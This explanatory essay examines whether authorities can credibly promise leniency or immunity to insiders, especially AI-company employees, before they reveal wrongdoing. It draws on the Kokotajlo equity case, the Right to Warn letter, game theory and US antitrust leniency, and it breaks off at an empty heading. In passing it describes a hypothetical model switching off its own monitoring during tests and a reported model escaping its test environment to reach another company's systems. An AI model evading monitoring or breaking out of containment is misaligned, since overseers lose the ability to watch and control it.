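# Leniency and immunity for insiders who report unsafe practices: can the promise be made before the disclosure?

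## What an insider risks by reporting, and who can promise what

People inside an organisation are often the first to know that it is doing something dangerous. An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or officer who knows of a practice from within, whether or not they took part in it. Governments and companies try to encourage insiders to report through laws against retaliation, lighter penalties for wrongdoers who come forward, protection from prosecution, and money. Most of these measures were developed in other fields, such as competition law and financial regulation, and since 2024 employees of AI companies have been asking for something comparable. All of them face the disclosure problem, which is one of timing. The insider wants to know what will happen to them before they speak, but the official who could tell them usually wants to hear the facts first.

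### Kokotajlo's equity and the Right to Warn letter

Daniel Kokotajlo faced a choice of this sort when he left OpenAI in April 2024, after two years working on governance and safety, mainly forecasting. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement. According to Kelsey Piper's reporting in Vox, quoted by Futurism, the agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the ownership stake they had already earned.

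Kokotajlo refused. On the forum LessWrong, the user simeon_c suggested that charitable funders reimburse him, and Kokotajlo replied that the equity had probably been about 85% of his family's net worth, meaning that the family gave up $85 for every $15 it kept. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, cites press estimates of $1.7 million to $2 million in its case history, *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. He gave up the equity to stay free to criticize, though he wrote that he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say.

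Within days of the Vox article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, NBC Los Angeles reported. It also promised to drop the non-disparagement terms. By that account Kokotajlo was never going to lose the money, but nobody had told him so when he decided. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining stayed in force throughout, so his decision left him free to criticise the company but not to disclose its confidential information.

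On 4 June 2024 he and twelve others published an open letter. Eleven of the thirteen came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six of them, four still working at OpenAI, withheld their names. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put four requests to the companies:

- Make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and do not punish such criticism by touching vested economic benefits.
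- Set up a verifiably anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- Support a culture in which staff can raise risk-related concerns openly, so long as they protect trade secrets.
- Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In their last request, the signatories asked to keep the freedom to go public until an adequate anonymous channel existed. They accepted that people should use that channel first once there was one.

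Some readers found the letter thin. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The same article suggested that the signatories' contracts kept them from saying more. An outsider can't tell whether they had little to report or a great deal that they couldn't disclose, because the letter would look much the same in either case.

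All four requests go to companies. None mentions prosecutors, and none deals with a signatory who had done something wrong.

### Three risks in one case

An invented case shows what the letter does and doesn't cover. Nora is an engineer at an AI developer. The law requires the company to send a regulator a safety report before it releases a model. In testing, the model switched off its own monitoring in 4 of 50 runs. Nora's manager wants to omit those runs. The report states that testers observed no such behaviour, and Nora signs it. Six months later, the company is preparing to release a stronger model, relying on the same tests. Nora wants to go to the regulator and bring the test logs.

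An insider's employer may punish her by firing her, sidelining her or withholding equity. Most American employees work at will, so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and the dispute afterwards is nearly always about motive. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three say that the company used pretexts to punish them for outspokenness or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says that they repeatedly broke clear policies on sensitive information. Korbak said that he got no details and nothing in writing. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* adds that security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and had found that some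 of them used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher.

The public record does not show who is right. An OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company does not fire employees for raising concerns. Whether that was true of these three dismissals depends on the company's reasons, and the company holds most of the evidence about those reasons.

The company may also sue Nora for damages for breach of confidence if she hands over the logs. They belong to the company, and she almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined. Jacob Hilton, another signatory of the letter, treated this risk as separate from dismissal. In a thread that InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections* quotes, he welcomed OpenAI's retreat on non-disparagement but warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages".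 He also said that OpenAI's earlier sign-on agreements linked the two risks by threatening staff with the loss of vested equity if the company fired them for cause, which included breach of confidentiality.

The remaining risk is prosecution. Before Nora thought of reporting anything, she signed a statement to a regulator that she knew was false. In the United States, knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a federal crime, and many other countries have similar offences. The regulator may also be able to fine her personally, and if the model later hurts someone, the victim may try to sue her. She would face all of these risks even if her employer forgave her.

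### The promises and the people who can make them

The insider faces risks from different parties, and each can usually give up only its own claims. The company can waive its right to sue but can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, and a prosecutor who declines to charge the insider can't get them their job back. Four terms describe most of what an insider might receive from the state.

Whistleblower protection forbids an employer to punish a person for reporting, but it does not excuse that person's own offences. Leniency is a reduced penalty, or none, for a wrongdoer who reports and cooperates. Immunity is a legal bar on punishing a person, or on using their statements against them, for specified conduct. A reward is a payment for information, usually a share of the penalty the information helps an authority collect.

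| Promise | Who grants it | Risk it removes or reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's own undertaking | The company | Dismissal, loss of equity, the company's own lawsuits | Prosecution, regulators' fines, claims by third parties |
| Whistleblower protection | The legislature; courts and labour agencies enforce it | Punishment by the employer; in some laws, contract claims over the report | The insider's own offences |
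| Leniency | A regulator for its own penalties, a prosecutor for charges, a court at sentencing | Part or all of the punishment for taking part | The employer, private claims, authorities outside the deal |
| Immunity | The legislature by statute, a prosecutor by agreement, a court by order | Punishment for the stated conduct, or use of the insider's statements | Conduct outside the stated terms, and usually the employer |
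| Reward | The legislature sets the terms; a regulator pays | None directly; it makes up for losses | Every legal risk |

An employer's promise directly addresses the first two risks and requires nothing from the state, but the employer is also the party the report will embarrass. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes OpenAI's published policy as quite general and short on specific guarantees. Most staff work at will, and the reporting channels run through the legal team, so Nora would be confiding in the same lawyers who would have to defend the company against her.

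Whistleblower law doesn't leave an insider's protection up to the company, but it mostly works after the insider has been punished. An insider who is fired can bring a claim, and a court or agency may eventually order back pay or reinstatement. The insider has to connect the dismissal to the report, which is hard even when the timing looks suspicious. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, discuss an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. They write that almost no one can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that the remaining staff draw their own conclusions. Gantt, a law student writing on the labour-law site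 OnLabor, similarly argues that a fired employee might win a wrongful termination claim, but a law meant to encourage reports has to assure people that they won't be fired in the first place.

A promise of leniency or immunity protects an insider only against the authorities it binds. A regulator can waive its own fine, but that does not bind a prosecutor. In the United States, a federal prosecutor's agreement usually binds only the office that signs it, so a state prosecutor may remain free to bring charges. A federal judge can also order immunity, at the prosecutor's request, for a witness who would otherwise refuse to testify for fear of self-incrimination. The government then cannot use the testimony, or leads from it, against the witness, but it may still prosecute using evidence it gathered independently.

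Rewards increase what an insider gains by reporting, rather than reducing the risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected in cases where the sanctions exceed $1 million, but its rules give them no amnesty. Nora could in principle receive an award and face a criminal charge as a result of the same report.

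Commenters in the LessWrong thread about Kokotajlo briefly argued over the same choice. After simeon_c proposed reimbursing him, another commenter replied that it might be better to fund a lawsuit over the equity terms. The commenter argued that a precedent that OpenAI could not take vested equity would reassure every former employee, whereas many of them might never hear about the chance of partial compensation from strangers. That seems right, because people can rely on a rule they know about before they act, while a later gift mainly helps the person who gets it. But a lawsuit can fail, and it would have taken far longer than the few days in which publicity moved OpenAI.

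### Bystanders and participants

Nora's colleague Sam ran the tests and knows about the 4 runs. He is a bystander, because he had no hand in the safety report and learned of the omission only when he read it. If he goes to the regulator, he may lose his job, and the company may sue him over the logs. He needs employment protection and some cover against the confidentiality claim. Leniency would not help him, because he has done nothing wrong and nothing he says incriminates him.

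Nora's position is worse than Sam's in two ways because she took part. First, her report is also a confession. Sam can show that the safety report left out 4 runs, but only Nora or her manager can say that they left them out on purpose, and she can't describe that conversation without describing her own part in it. The more useful her evidence is to the regulator, the more dangerous it is to her. Second, her participation weakens the protection that she shares with Sam. Whistleblower laws forbid an employer to fire someone for reporting, but they generally still let it fire someone for misconduct, such as knowingly signing a false safety report. The company would no doubt cite this as a lawful reason to dismiss her.

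So a participant needs leniency or immunity as well as whistleblower protection, and the two have to come from different people. A real objection to granting leniency or immunity is that Nora did sign. A state that forgives everyone who confesses will sometimes forgive people who deserved punishment, and may make the next engineer a little readier to sign. The reply is that without her the regulator may never learn that the omission was deliberate.

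The distinction between Nora and Sam is less clear in practice. Suppose Sam had formatted the results table after someone else deleted the 4 runs, and had noticed the deletion. Lawyers might disagree about whether he had helped to make a false statement, and Sam couldn't settle the question alone. An insider who doesn't know whether they count as a participant has to plan as if they do, so offers that help only bystanders will fail to reassure some actual bystanders.

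### Dangerous but lawful

The case so far is based on the assumption that somebody broke the law, but much of what worries AI employees may involve no offence. Hilton and colleagues' main complaint about existing law was that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

Sayidali and colleagues give an example from the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. They argue that it is unclear whether American law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and warned a government body. Protections for private-sector workers generally cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of legal violations. Federal government employees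 have broader protection because their statute also covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety. AI-specific laws and bills have begun to include similar protection.

The narrower rule has some merit. A violation is fairly definite, whereas competent engineers disagree about what is dangerous, and companies fear that a loose standard would let any disgruntled employee publish trade secrets in the name of safety. But under the narrow rule, insiders must judge whether a violation has occurred, in an area with little settled law, before deciding whether it is safe to speak.

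Nora's case changes if no law requires a safety report and the company sends none. The model still switches off its monitoring in the same 4 runs, and Nora still approves the release. She may feel as responsible as before, but she has probably committed no crime, so an offer of leniency does not help her. She also won't receive a reward that depends on a penalty, because there is no violation to penalise. Like Sam, she needs protection from her employer and from its confidentiality claims, but the law is least likely to provide it in this case. If the company then tells its investors that the tests were clean, and Nora drafts the statement, she may be a participant again. Her legal exposure would come from the false statement and not from the release, which would still be lawful.

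## Why a promise is hard to obtain before the facts are revealed

Suppose that before handing over the test logs, Nora asks a prosecutor to promise not to charge her over the false safety report. Both could gain from a deal. The prosecutor would learn that a company had lied about a dangerous model, and Nora could stop worrying that someone else will expose her part in it. They may still fail to reach one, because either Nora has to reveal the facts before she has the promise, or the prosecutor has to make the promise before knowing the facts.

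### The order of moves

Their dealings have four steps:

1. Nora approaches the prosecutor and hints at what she knows.
2. The prosecutor promises her immunity, or declines.
3. Nora reveals the facts, or walks away.
4. The prosecutor, who now has the facts, keeps the promise or breaks it.

Game theorists work through a sequence like this from the end, since each person's best choice depends on what the other will do afterwards. We assume for now that no court would enforce the promise, that the prosecutor needs nothing more from Nora after step 3, and that no future informant will hear how she fared. At step 4, a prosecutor who cares only about convictions then has every reason to charge her. Nora expects this at step 3, so she walks away. The promise at step 2 is therefore worthless, and she might as well not have approached the prosecutor. The regulator still believes that the tests were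 clean, even though neither Nora nor the prosecutor has made a mistake.

The economist Kenneth Arrow described a similar problem in the market for inventions in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth to them until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. An inventor who explains a new process to a manufacturer in the hope of selling it has given it away. Nora stands to lose more than the inventor, who loses only the price, because her information can also convict her. If the deal collapses after she has spoken, she is worse off than if she had never offered it.

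Arrow mentioned two ways around the paradox. The seller may keep legal rights over how the buyer uses the information, as an inventor does with a patent. Or the buyer may judge the information by what similar information has usually been worth, although Arrow expected buyers who relied on averages to make poor purchases. Both methods have counterparts in the law on informants.

American defence lawyers also have to disclose facts before they can obtain a promise. Thomson Reuters' *Navigating the Cooperation Process in a Federal White Collar Criminal Investigation* (2017), a guide for practitioners, begins with an attorney proffer, in which the lawyer previews what the client could say. The lawyer asks only afterwards whether the government found the information truthful and useful, and what kind of agreement it is likely to offer.

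### How reliable the promise has to be

Nora doesn't need certainty. She needs the promise to be reliable enough that reporting looks better than silence, and a simple inequality gives the point at which it does. She should report if

(1 − k)cS + r − m < dS

The left side is the insider's expected loss from reporting. S is the sanction for what she did, k is the chance that the authority keeps its promise, and c is the chance that a court convicts her if it doesn't. r is her personal loss from reporting, such as losing work and friends, and m is the moral value she places on reporting, which offsets the losses. The right side is her expected loss from silence, where d is the chance that the authority catches her anyway.

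The numbers below are invented. The first row uses S = 100, c = 0.8, r = 4, m = 0 and d = 0.1, and each later row changes one of these values.

| Change | Condition | Reliability Nora needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80(1 − k) + 4 < 10 | k above 0.925 |
| She is likelier to be caught: d = 0.4 | 80(1 − k) + 4 < 40 | k above 0.55 |
| Her statements are hard to use against her: c = 0.2 | 20(1 − k) + 4 < 10 | k above 0.7 |
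| She feels strongly that she ought to report: m = 20 | 80(1 − k) − 16 < 10 | k above 0.675 |
| The sanction doubles: S = 200 | 160(1 − k) + 4 < 20 | k above 0.9 |
| She is very unlikely to be caught: d = 0.04 | 80(1 − k) + 4 < 4 | No promise is enough |

In the first row, Nora would accept the promise only if she put the chance of betrayal below about 1 in 13. With d at 0.4, she would accept a promise with only slightly better than even odds of being kept. A promise of immunity therefore works best on people who already expect the authority to catch them, and worst on those whose information the authority could not get any other way.

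Harsher penalties don't help much, because the sanction appears on both sides of the inequality, so raising it makes both silence and a broken promise more dangerous. However large S becomes, Nora still needs k to be above 0.875, which is 1 − d/c. In the last row, the personal cost of reporting equals the expected cost of silence, so even perfect immunity gives her no reason to speak. She would also need a reward, job protection or a stronger conscience. For Sam, who faces no sanction, the inequality reduces to r < m.

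The inequality leaves out timing. Nora is in danger as soon as she reports, while the consequences of staying silent may not come until years later. Many people would give more weight to the nearer danger and want a more reliable promise than the table suggests. The value of d can also change. If Nora learns that Sam is talking to a lawyer, staying silent immediately becomes riskier for her.

### What makes an authority keep its word

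Nora has to estimate k, and for that she has to look at step 4 from the prosecutor's side. Let T be the value of the testimony the prosecutor still needs from her, F the value of the trust of future informants, and G the gain from prosecuting her. The prosecutor does better to keep the promise when

T + F > G

Suppose convicting Nora is worth 10 to the prosecutor and her evidence against her manager is worth 8. If breaking the promise would also scare off one future informant worth 5, keeping it is the better choice, by 13 to 10. But once the manager has pleaded guilty, Nora's testimony is worth nothing, so keeping the promise is worth only 5 and the prosecutor does better by convicting her.

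G can arise without bad faith. A model Nora approved may have hurt people in the meantime, and a prosecutor may honestly come to think that letting her off would wrong them. Or the office may have passed to a new prosecutor who never made the promise and doesn't feel bound by it. For Nora, these all lower k in the same way.

Defence lawyers described this bind in Bloomberg Law's *Executives Face Perils When Confessing to DOJ as Companies Gain* (2023). The US Department of Justice (DOJ) had just published guidelines that offered leniency to companies that disclosed their own offences and encouraged them to produce evidence against their staff. Executives who wanted to confess had no similar guidelines, and their chances of avoiding prison varied with the prosecutor, the district and the judge. Joel Cohen, a former federal prosecutor, compared confessing to "jumping off a cliff, hoping that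 there's a net". He added that experience gives a lawyer some idea of where the net is, and that not jumping might also be horrible.

Sarah Hall, who used to work in the department's fraud section, pointed to a danger at step 1. A lawyer who approaches prosecutors unprompted has to reveal enough to interest them, and that may be enough for them to investigate the client on their own. The inequality above leaves out this risk. Suppose that Nora trusts the promise completely (k = 1), but there is a 1 in 4 chance that the prosecutor turns her away, and being turned away raises her chance of being caught from 0.1 to 0.3. Her expected loss from approaching is then 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 30 = 10.5, against 10 for silence, so she stays quiet despite trusting the promise.

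Other lawyers described later risks. Zachary Terwilliger, a former US attorney, said that a lawyer may ask for full immunity only to hear that prosecutors have enough evidence without the client, which means T is already low. Prosecutors may also cancel a tentative deal if they catch the client in a lie, and a judge may ignore their recommendation against prison. These risks compound. If Nora has a 95% chance of satisfying the prosecutors and a 95% chance that the judge follows their advice, her overall chance is about 90%, below the 92.5% she needs in the first row of the table.

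A Department of Justice spokesman disputed that individuals had no guidance, pointing to sentencing guidelines, the *Principles of Federal Prosecution* and the leniency programme for antitrust offences. The *Principles* list considerations for prosecutors to weigh before they agree not to charge someone in return for cooperation. A lawyer can learn from this list what will count, but not how a particular prosecutor will weigh it. In April 2023, several of the lawyers doubted that the department would go further for individuals, and some conceded that it had good reasons to keep its discretion.

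### What a blind promise would cost the authority

One reason is that an authority can regret a promise it makes before it knows the facts. Suppose the prosecutor grants Nora immunity for whatever she is about to say. She might turn out to be the person who ordered the false report, or she might know nothing of use.

Immunity of this kind appeals most to the people who face the largest sanctions. If everyone trusts the promise completely, and r is still 4 and d is still 0.1, only someone whose sanction exceeds 40 is better off reporting. A junior tester who faces a sanction of 30 stays silent, because the expected loss is 3 from silence and 4 from reporting. Nora's manager, who faces 300, reports at once. The manager may well know more than the tester, and a prosecutor may have good reasons to make a deal with him, but would want to know that he was the manager before granting him immunity.

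A promise made before the facts are known may also weaken deterrence. In *Non-Prosecution of Corporations*, Alexander and Lee (2018) examine how non-prosecution agreements, in which a prosecutor agrees in writing not to charge a company that meets stated conditions, affect both deterrence and cooperation.

Casey and Niblett argue in *Noise Reduction* that an agency that pays for tips should worry more about getting too many bad ones than about getting too few. They compare two American schemes. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it, and bears a cost if the case fails. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, an informant reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) without having to sue or bear that cost. In their model, the risk of loss deters people with weak information, while those with strong information still come forward.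 They conclude that raising informants' costs and lowering their rewards can often improve enforcement.

They also quote figures, collected by David Kwok, on 5,054 False Claims Act cases up to September 2009. The DOJ had declined to join 3,920 of them. The government recovered something in only 6% of those cases, compared with 95% of the cases the DOJ joined. The gap overstates the difference in quality, since the DOJ's resources help a case succeed. Still, the DOJ had declined to join more than three-quarters of the cases, even under a scheme that is supposed to deter weak ones.

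Casey and Niblett write about rewards, but their argument also applies to immunity. Few people would confess to a crime merely to pass on a rumour, so an unprotected confession is some evidence that the person is serious. Under a blind promise, confessing carries little risk, and the prosecutor loses that evidence. However, their remedy of placing a burden on the person who reports makes Nora's problem worse. If the burden raised r from 4 to 9, she would need k to be almost 0.99.

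### When the authority makes the first approach

Instead of waiting for an insider to come forward, a regulator that suspected Nora's company could write to the testing team and offer leniency to anyone who explained the missing runs. But everyone who read the letter would learn what the regulator suspected, possibly including the manager, who could then delete the logs or agree on a story with the others. The regulator can avoid this by making a general offer to the whole industry, which reveals nothing about any one company. However, a general offer is less likely to make Nora think that the regulator is close to finding her.

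Kapon (2023), in *Persuasion in Evidentiary Mechanisms*, asks how a regulator that already has some evidence should reveal it. In the model, two wrongdoers each decide whether to inform. If both stay silent, they keep their gains unless the regulator can prove the case without an informer. If only one informs, the informer receives a reduced punishment and the other receives the full one. Each therefore hopes the other will stay silent, but is better off informing if the other is going to inform. Both may inform or both may stay silent, and Kapon judges each way of revealing the evidence by its worst possible result for the regulator.

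An example with two coins shows how much the outcome depends on what each wrongdoer sees. The regulator's evidence is strong only if both coins come up heads. If both wrongdoers stay silent, each gets a payoff of −1 when the evidence is strong and 2 otherwise. Whatever the coins show, if only one informs, the informant gets 1 and the other gets −2, and if both inform, each gets 0. If the regulator shows both coins to both wrongdoers, they can safely stay silent unless both are heads, so it may get informants only one time in four.

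Now suppose that the regulator shows the first coin to the first person and shows the second person nothing.

- If the first person sees heads, there is an even chance that the other coin is heads too. Silence is then worth at most 0.5 on average, while informing on a silent partner is worth 1, so he informs.
- The second person knows that there is an even chance that her partner has seen heads and will inform. Silence gives her −2 in that case and at best 2 otherwise, an average of 0. Informing gives her at least 0 or 1, an average of 0.5, so she informs.
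- If the first person sees tails, he knows that his partner will inform anyway. He informs too, because 0 is better than −2.

Both inform in all four cases, although the evidence is strong in only one. Talking to each other first wouldn't prevent this. Even someone who plans to inform wants the partner to stay silent and would urge it, so neither can trust the other's reassurances.

In a more general version, the strength of the evidence is the probability that the regulator could prove the case without an informant. Kapon finds that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, the regulator does best to seek informants when this probability is above some threshold and to give up on them below it. Showing Nora evidence raises d in her inequality, and a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 lets her accept a much less reliable promise. A regulator that has never doubted the safety report most needs an insider,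 but the method helps it least because it has no evidence to show her.

The regulator also has a credibility problem in this model, because it will be tempted to hint at strong evidence when it has little. Kapon suggests that a costly investigation can be a believable sign that the evidence is strong, particularly if the regulator must publish how many of its investigations end in successful prosecutions. A rule could forbid contact for a fixed period, to stop the regulator from approaching the second person as soon as the first hesitates. The DOJ already makes similar offers under the name affirmative amnesty. When investigators find evidence of a second cartel (a group of firms that secretly agree not to compete), they may show it to one member and offer amnesty.

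The method would be risky in Nora's case. Kapon recommends showing the evidence privately to the person least tempted to inform. That is probably her manager, who gains most from the release and may be able to delete the logs. In the model, wrongdoers can't conceal evidence. Kapon leaves this for further work and warns that a regulator would have to avoid prompting concealment. The proof that talking can't help the wrongdoers also doesn't generally extend to groups of more than two.

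### Whether such a promise is impossible

The four-step argument relied on several assumptions, and the obstacle shrinks or disappears when one of them fails. Some insiders may therefore be able to get a reliable promise before speaking.

The argument assumed that the authority makes a tailored promise, meaning a promise to one person about one set of facts. An authority can instead publish a categorical offer to anyone who meets stated conditions, before it knows of any particular case. It might announce that it will not seek charges against anyone who signed a false safety report, as long as they come forward before an investigation begins, hand over every relevant document and did not order the falsehood. Nora can compare this offer with what she did without telling anyone. The conditions also protect the authority, because the offer doesn't cover her manager. Competition authorities already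 make similar offers to members of cartels.

A categorical offer resembles Arrow's suggestion that a buyer go by the average value of a class of information. It has the weakness he expected, since the authority will let some people off in return for very little. It also leaves Nora with some doubt, because k is now the chance that the authority agrees she met the conditions. If she proposed the sentence that hid the 4 runs and her manager approved it, each could claim that the other gave the order.

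Four other conditions can make a promise believable, whether it is tailored or categorical.

**Enforceability.** If a court will enforce the authority's promise, step 4 no longer depends on what the authority prefers. A legal bar on using Nora's statements against her resembles the rights that Arrow's seller might keep over the use of information. Arrow doubted that any legal protection could be complete, because using information tends to reveal it. Immunity has a similar weakness. A prosecutor who has heard Nora's story knows where to look, and Nora may find it hard to show that later evidence came from her statements. Rewards also raise the question of enforcement. As Casey and Niblett explain, an informant who brings a successful False Claims Act case receives a share of the recovery under rules in the statute. In the SEC's scheme, the Commission chooses the amount within a fixed range,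 and no court can review that choice.

An authority that deals repeatedly with the same defence lawyers has a lot of reputation to lose by breaking a promise (a large F), as long as those lawyers find out. Secret negotiations make broken promises harder to discover. A newly created AI regulator would have no record for lawyers to consult, so Nora's lawyer couldn't tell her what protection it usually gives.

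**Testimony still to be given.** Nora can keep T high by choosing the order of her disclosures. Once she hands over the logs, the prosecutor can use them without her, but still needs her to testify about the conversation with her manager. This protection ends when the trial does, and it is weak if the manager is likely to confess.

An insider would be safe if the prosecutor received her facts only after being bound to keep the promise. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, study agents that can make disclosure conditional in this way. Each player chooses a device that determines both what the player does and whether to reveal private information, depending on the devices the others have chosen. They prove that these devices let the players reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as if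 the others punished them. These include efficient outcomes, in which nobody could gain without someone else losing.

Their main example is a territorial dispute in which country 1 doesn't know whether country 2 is strong or weak. Suppose a strong country 2 would win a war with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3, victory is worth 1, and fighting costs each side 0.1. If country 1 thinks the chance of a strong opponent is below two in three, it offers 0.2 of the territory. A weak country 2 would accept, but a strong one expects 0.6 from fighting, so it fights. It could let inspectors in to see its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, and country 1 would attack there. With a conditional device, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has bound itself to offer 0.7 and not to attack. Country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and country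 1 gets 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it could expect from war.

Nora's position is much like country 2's, since her evidence also incriminates her. DiGiovanni and Clifton also show that the countries would not need the device if country 2 could reveal only its strength. Similarly, if Nora had an email in which her manager ordered someone else to delete the runs, she could send it without revealing her own part.

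The general result assumes that the players can't fake what they reveal, that each can inspect the other's commitment, and that nobody can back out. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that present human institutions and AI systems lack the transparency and power of commitment this requires, and they offer the result as an ideal standard. They show how programs that read each other's source code could come close to it, but each side would still have to prove that it runs the code it has shown. Nora can't inspect a prosecutor's future decisions in that way. The result does establish that secrecy alone doesn't rule out a deal, since the facts in the model stay hidden until the commitments are in place. The model's commitment devices make this possible without a trusted third party, but people who lack such devices may need one, for instance someone who holds Nora's account and releases it only after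 the prosecutor has signed.

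## Published leniency rules: the antitrust model

Competition authorities have offered leniency to cartel members on published terms for decades. Many of them copied the programme run by the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice. Disclosure is especially risky for cartel insiders, because most people who know much about a cartel have committed a crime by taking part, and individuals convicted of price fixing in the United States face up to ten years in prison. The Division therefore offers leniency to cartel members as a class, including members of cartels it doesn't yet know about.

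The Division has had a leniency programme since 1978, but for the first fifteen years it kept wide discretion over each application, so companies could not be sure that confessing would earn them leniency. In August 1993 it published a new policy that made leniency automatic for a qualifying company that confessed before an investigation began. A policy for individuals followed in 1994. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The Antitrust Division's Corporate Leniency Policy* (1999), the text of an official's speech, applications rose more than twentyfold, to about two a month. Fines also rose steeply in those years, so the new rules were probably not the only cause.

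### Conditions that an applicant can read first

Suppose three companies that make industrial pumps secretly agree on their prices, and Ana, a sales manager at one of them, has attended the meetings. She can look up the current terms for leniency in *Criminal Enforcement* (2022), a chapter of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for federal prosecutors. An applicant who meets those terms will face no criminal charge for the cartel. A company can qualify in two ways, which the Department's Antitrust Division calls Type A and Type B, and an individual can apply alone.

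| | Company, Type A | Company, Type B | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Division may already know | Nothing from any other source; no investigation has begun | Something, but not enough to make a lasting conviction of the applicant likely | Nothing from any other source; no investigation has begun |
| When to report | Promptly after discovery | Promptly after discovery | No stated deadline after discovery |
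| What to tell | Everything, with continuing cooperation | Everything, with cooperation that advances the investigation | Everything, with continuing cooperation |
| Repair | Best efforts to compensate victims, remedy the harm and improve compliance | The same | None stated |
| Role in the cartel | Coerced nobody; clearly not the leader or originator | The same, and leniency must not be unfair to others | Coerced nobody; clearly not the leader or originator |
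| Who escapes charges | The company and all current staff who cooperate | The company; staff only if the Division agrees | The applicant |

Ana can check most of this from memory, including whether she started the scheme or threatened anyone into joining it. But she can't know whether somebody else has already reached the Division. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Antitrust Division's Leniency Program* (2008), which the Division updated in 2017 and has since replaced, explained that an anonymous complaint, a private lawsuit or a press report could be enough to rule out Type A.

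A company in that position can still try for Type B. An individual has no equivalent, and the Division will consider her for immunity or a non-prosecution agreement only case by case. So a colleague who took part can lose her automatic protection because of a bystander's tip. The Division now pays for such tips under a reward programme it announced in July 2025, as Axinn's *Conspiracy Theories Newsletter, 2026 Edition* (2026) recounts.

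Type B also depends on facts the applicant can't see. The Division decides in its "sole discretion" whether the existing evidence would sustain a conviction. It also weighs the applicant's role, criminal record and timing to decide whether leniency would be unfair to the others. A lawyer can advise Ana's company that it has a good chance of leniency, but can't promise it.

Only one company per cartel can receive leniency. In *Recent Developments Relating to the Antitrust Division's Corporate Leniency Program*, Hammond (2009), then the Division's senior official for criminal enforcement, said that the second company to apply had sometimes been only hours behind the first.

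The rule makes silence riskier, so Ana doesn't have to trust the Division as much. In the earlier invented example, Nora had a 10% chance of detection, and the promise had to be more than 92.5% reliable. Suppose Ana starts from the same figures, but each of the two rival companies also has an independent 10% chance of confessing. Her chance of detection rises to about 27%, and the promise only has to be a little over 71% reliable.

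### From the marker to the final letter

Ana's lawyer first asks for a marker, a place in the queue for leniency that the Division holds for a limited time while the applicant gathers the facts. The lawyer has to report some evidence that the client has committed a criminal antitrust offence, describe its general nature, name the client, and identify the industry closely enough for the Division to check whether the place is free. While Ana holds the marker, nobody else can get one for the same conspiracy, including her employer.

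The Division deliberately sets a low threshold for a marker. Its 2017 guidance gave the example of an employee who, after a compliance talk, tells the company's lawyer about an overheard conversation on price fixing. That would be enough for a marker if one was available. The marker commonly lasted 30 days at first, and the Division could extend it for an applicant working in good faith. In limited circumstances, a lawyer could hold the client's place for two or three days before naming the client.

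A marker lets the insider disclose a little, find out whether the offer is still open, and only then go into detail. Some risk remains because the marker only reserves a place, and the Division hasn't yet agreed in writing not to prosecute. If Ana's application then fails, the Division still knows her name and which industry to look at.

Next, the Division issues a conditional leniency letter, promising not to prosecute as long as the applicant proves eligible and keeps cooperating. Before it issues the letter, the applicant must admit to a crime, and the Division may insist on interviewing executives who took part. In the 1990s, when there were no markers, companies received the letter much earlier, sometimes before they had conducted an internal investigation. Markers gave applicants time to investigate, but they also delayed the written promise until after the applicant has disclosed much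 of what it knows. Until then, the applicant relies on the published policy and the Division's practice of following it.

Applicants who confess early often learn later that the cartel was bigger than they thought. If they haven't tried to hide anything and still meet the conditions, the Division extends the promise to the newly discovered conduct. It also keeps applicants' identities confidential unless they have already disclosed them or the Division has to. Under a policy described in the 1999 speech, it doesn't share their information with foreign competition authorities without their consent. Without the extended promise and the limit on sharing, a company that confessed to one price-fixing scheme might be charged over a wider one or fined abroad.

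The final letter makes the promise unconditional. The Division normally sends it only after the investigation and any trials are over, which can take years. By then it needs no more testimony from the applicant, so only concern for its reputation, or a court, makes it keep the promise. Its reputation was good by 2009. Hammond counted more than 100 conditional letters since 1993 and one revocation, a rate of less than 1%. That rate would satisfy an insider who needed to be 92.5% sure that the Division would keep its promise, although the count leaves out applicants whom the Division turned away before they had a letter.

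### Employees, with their company or without it

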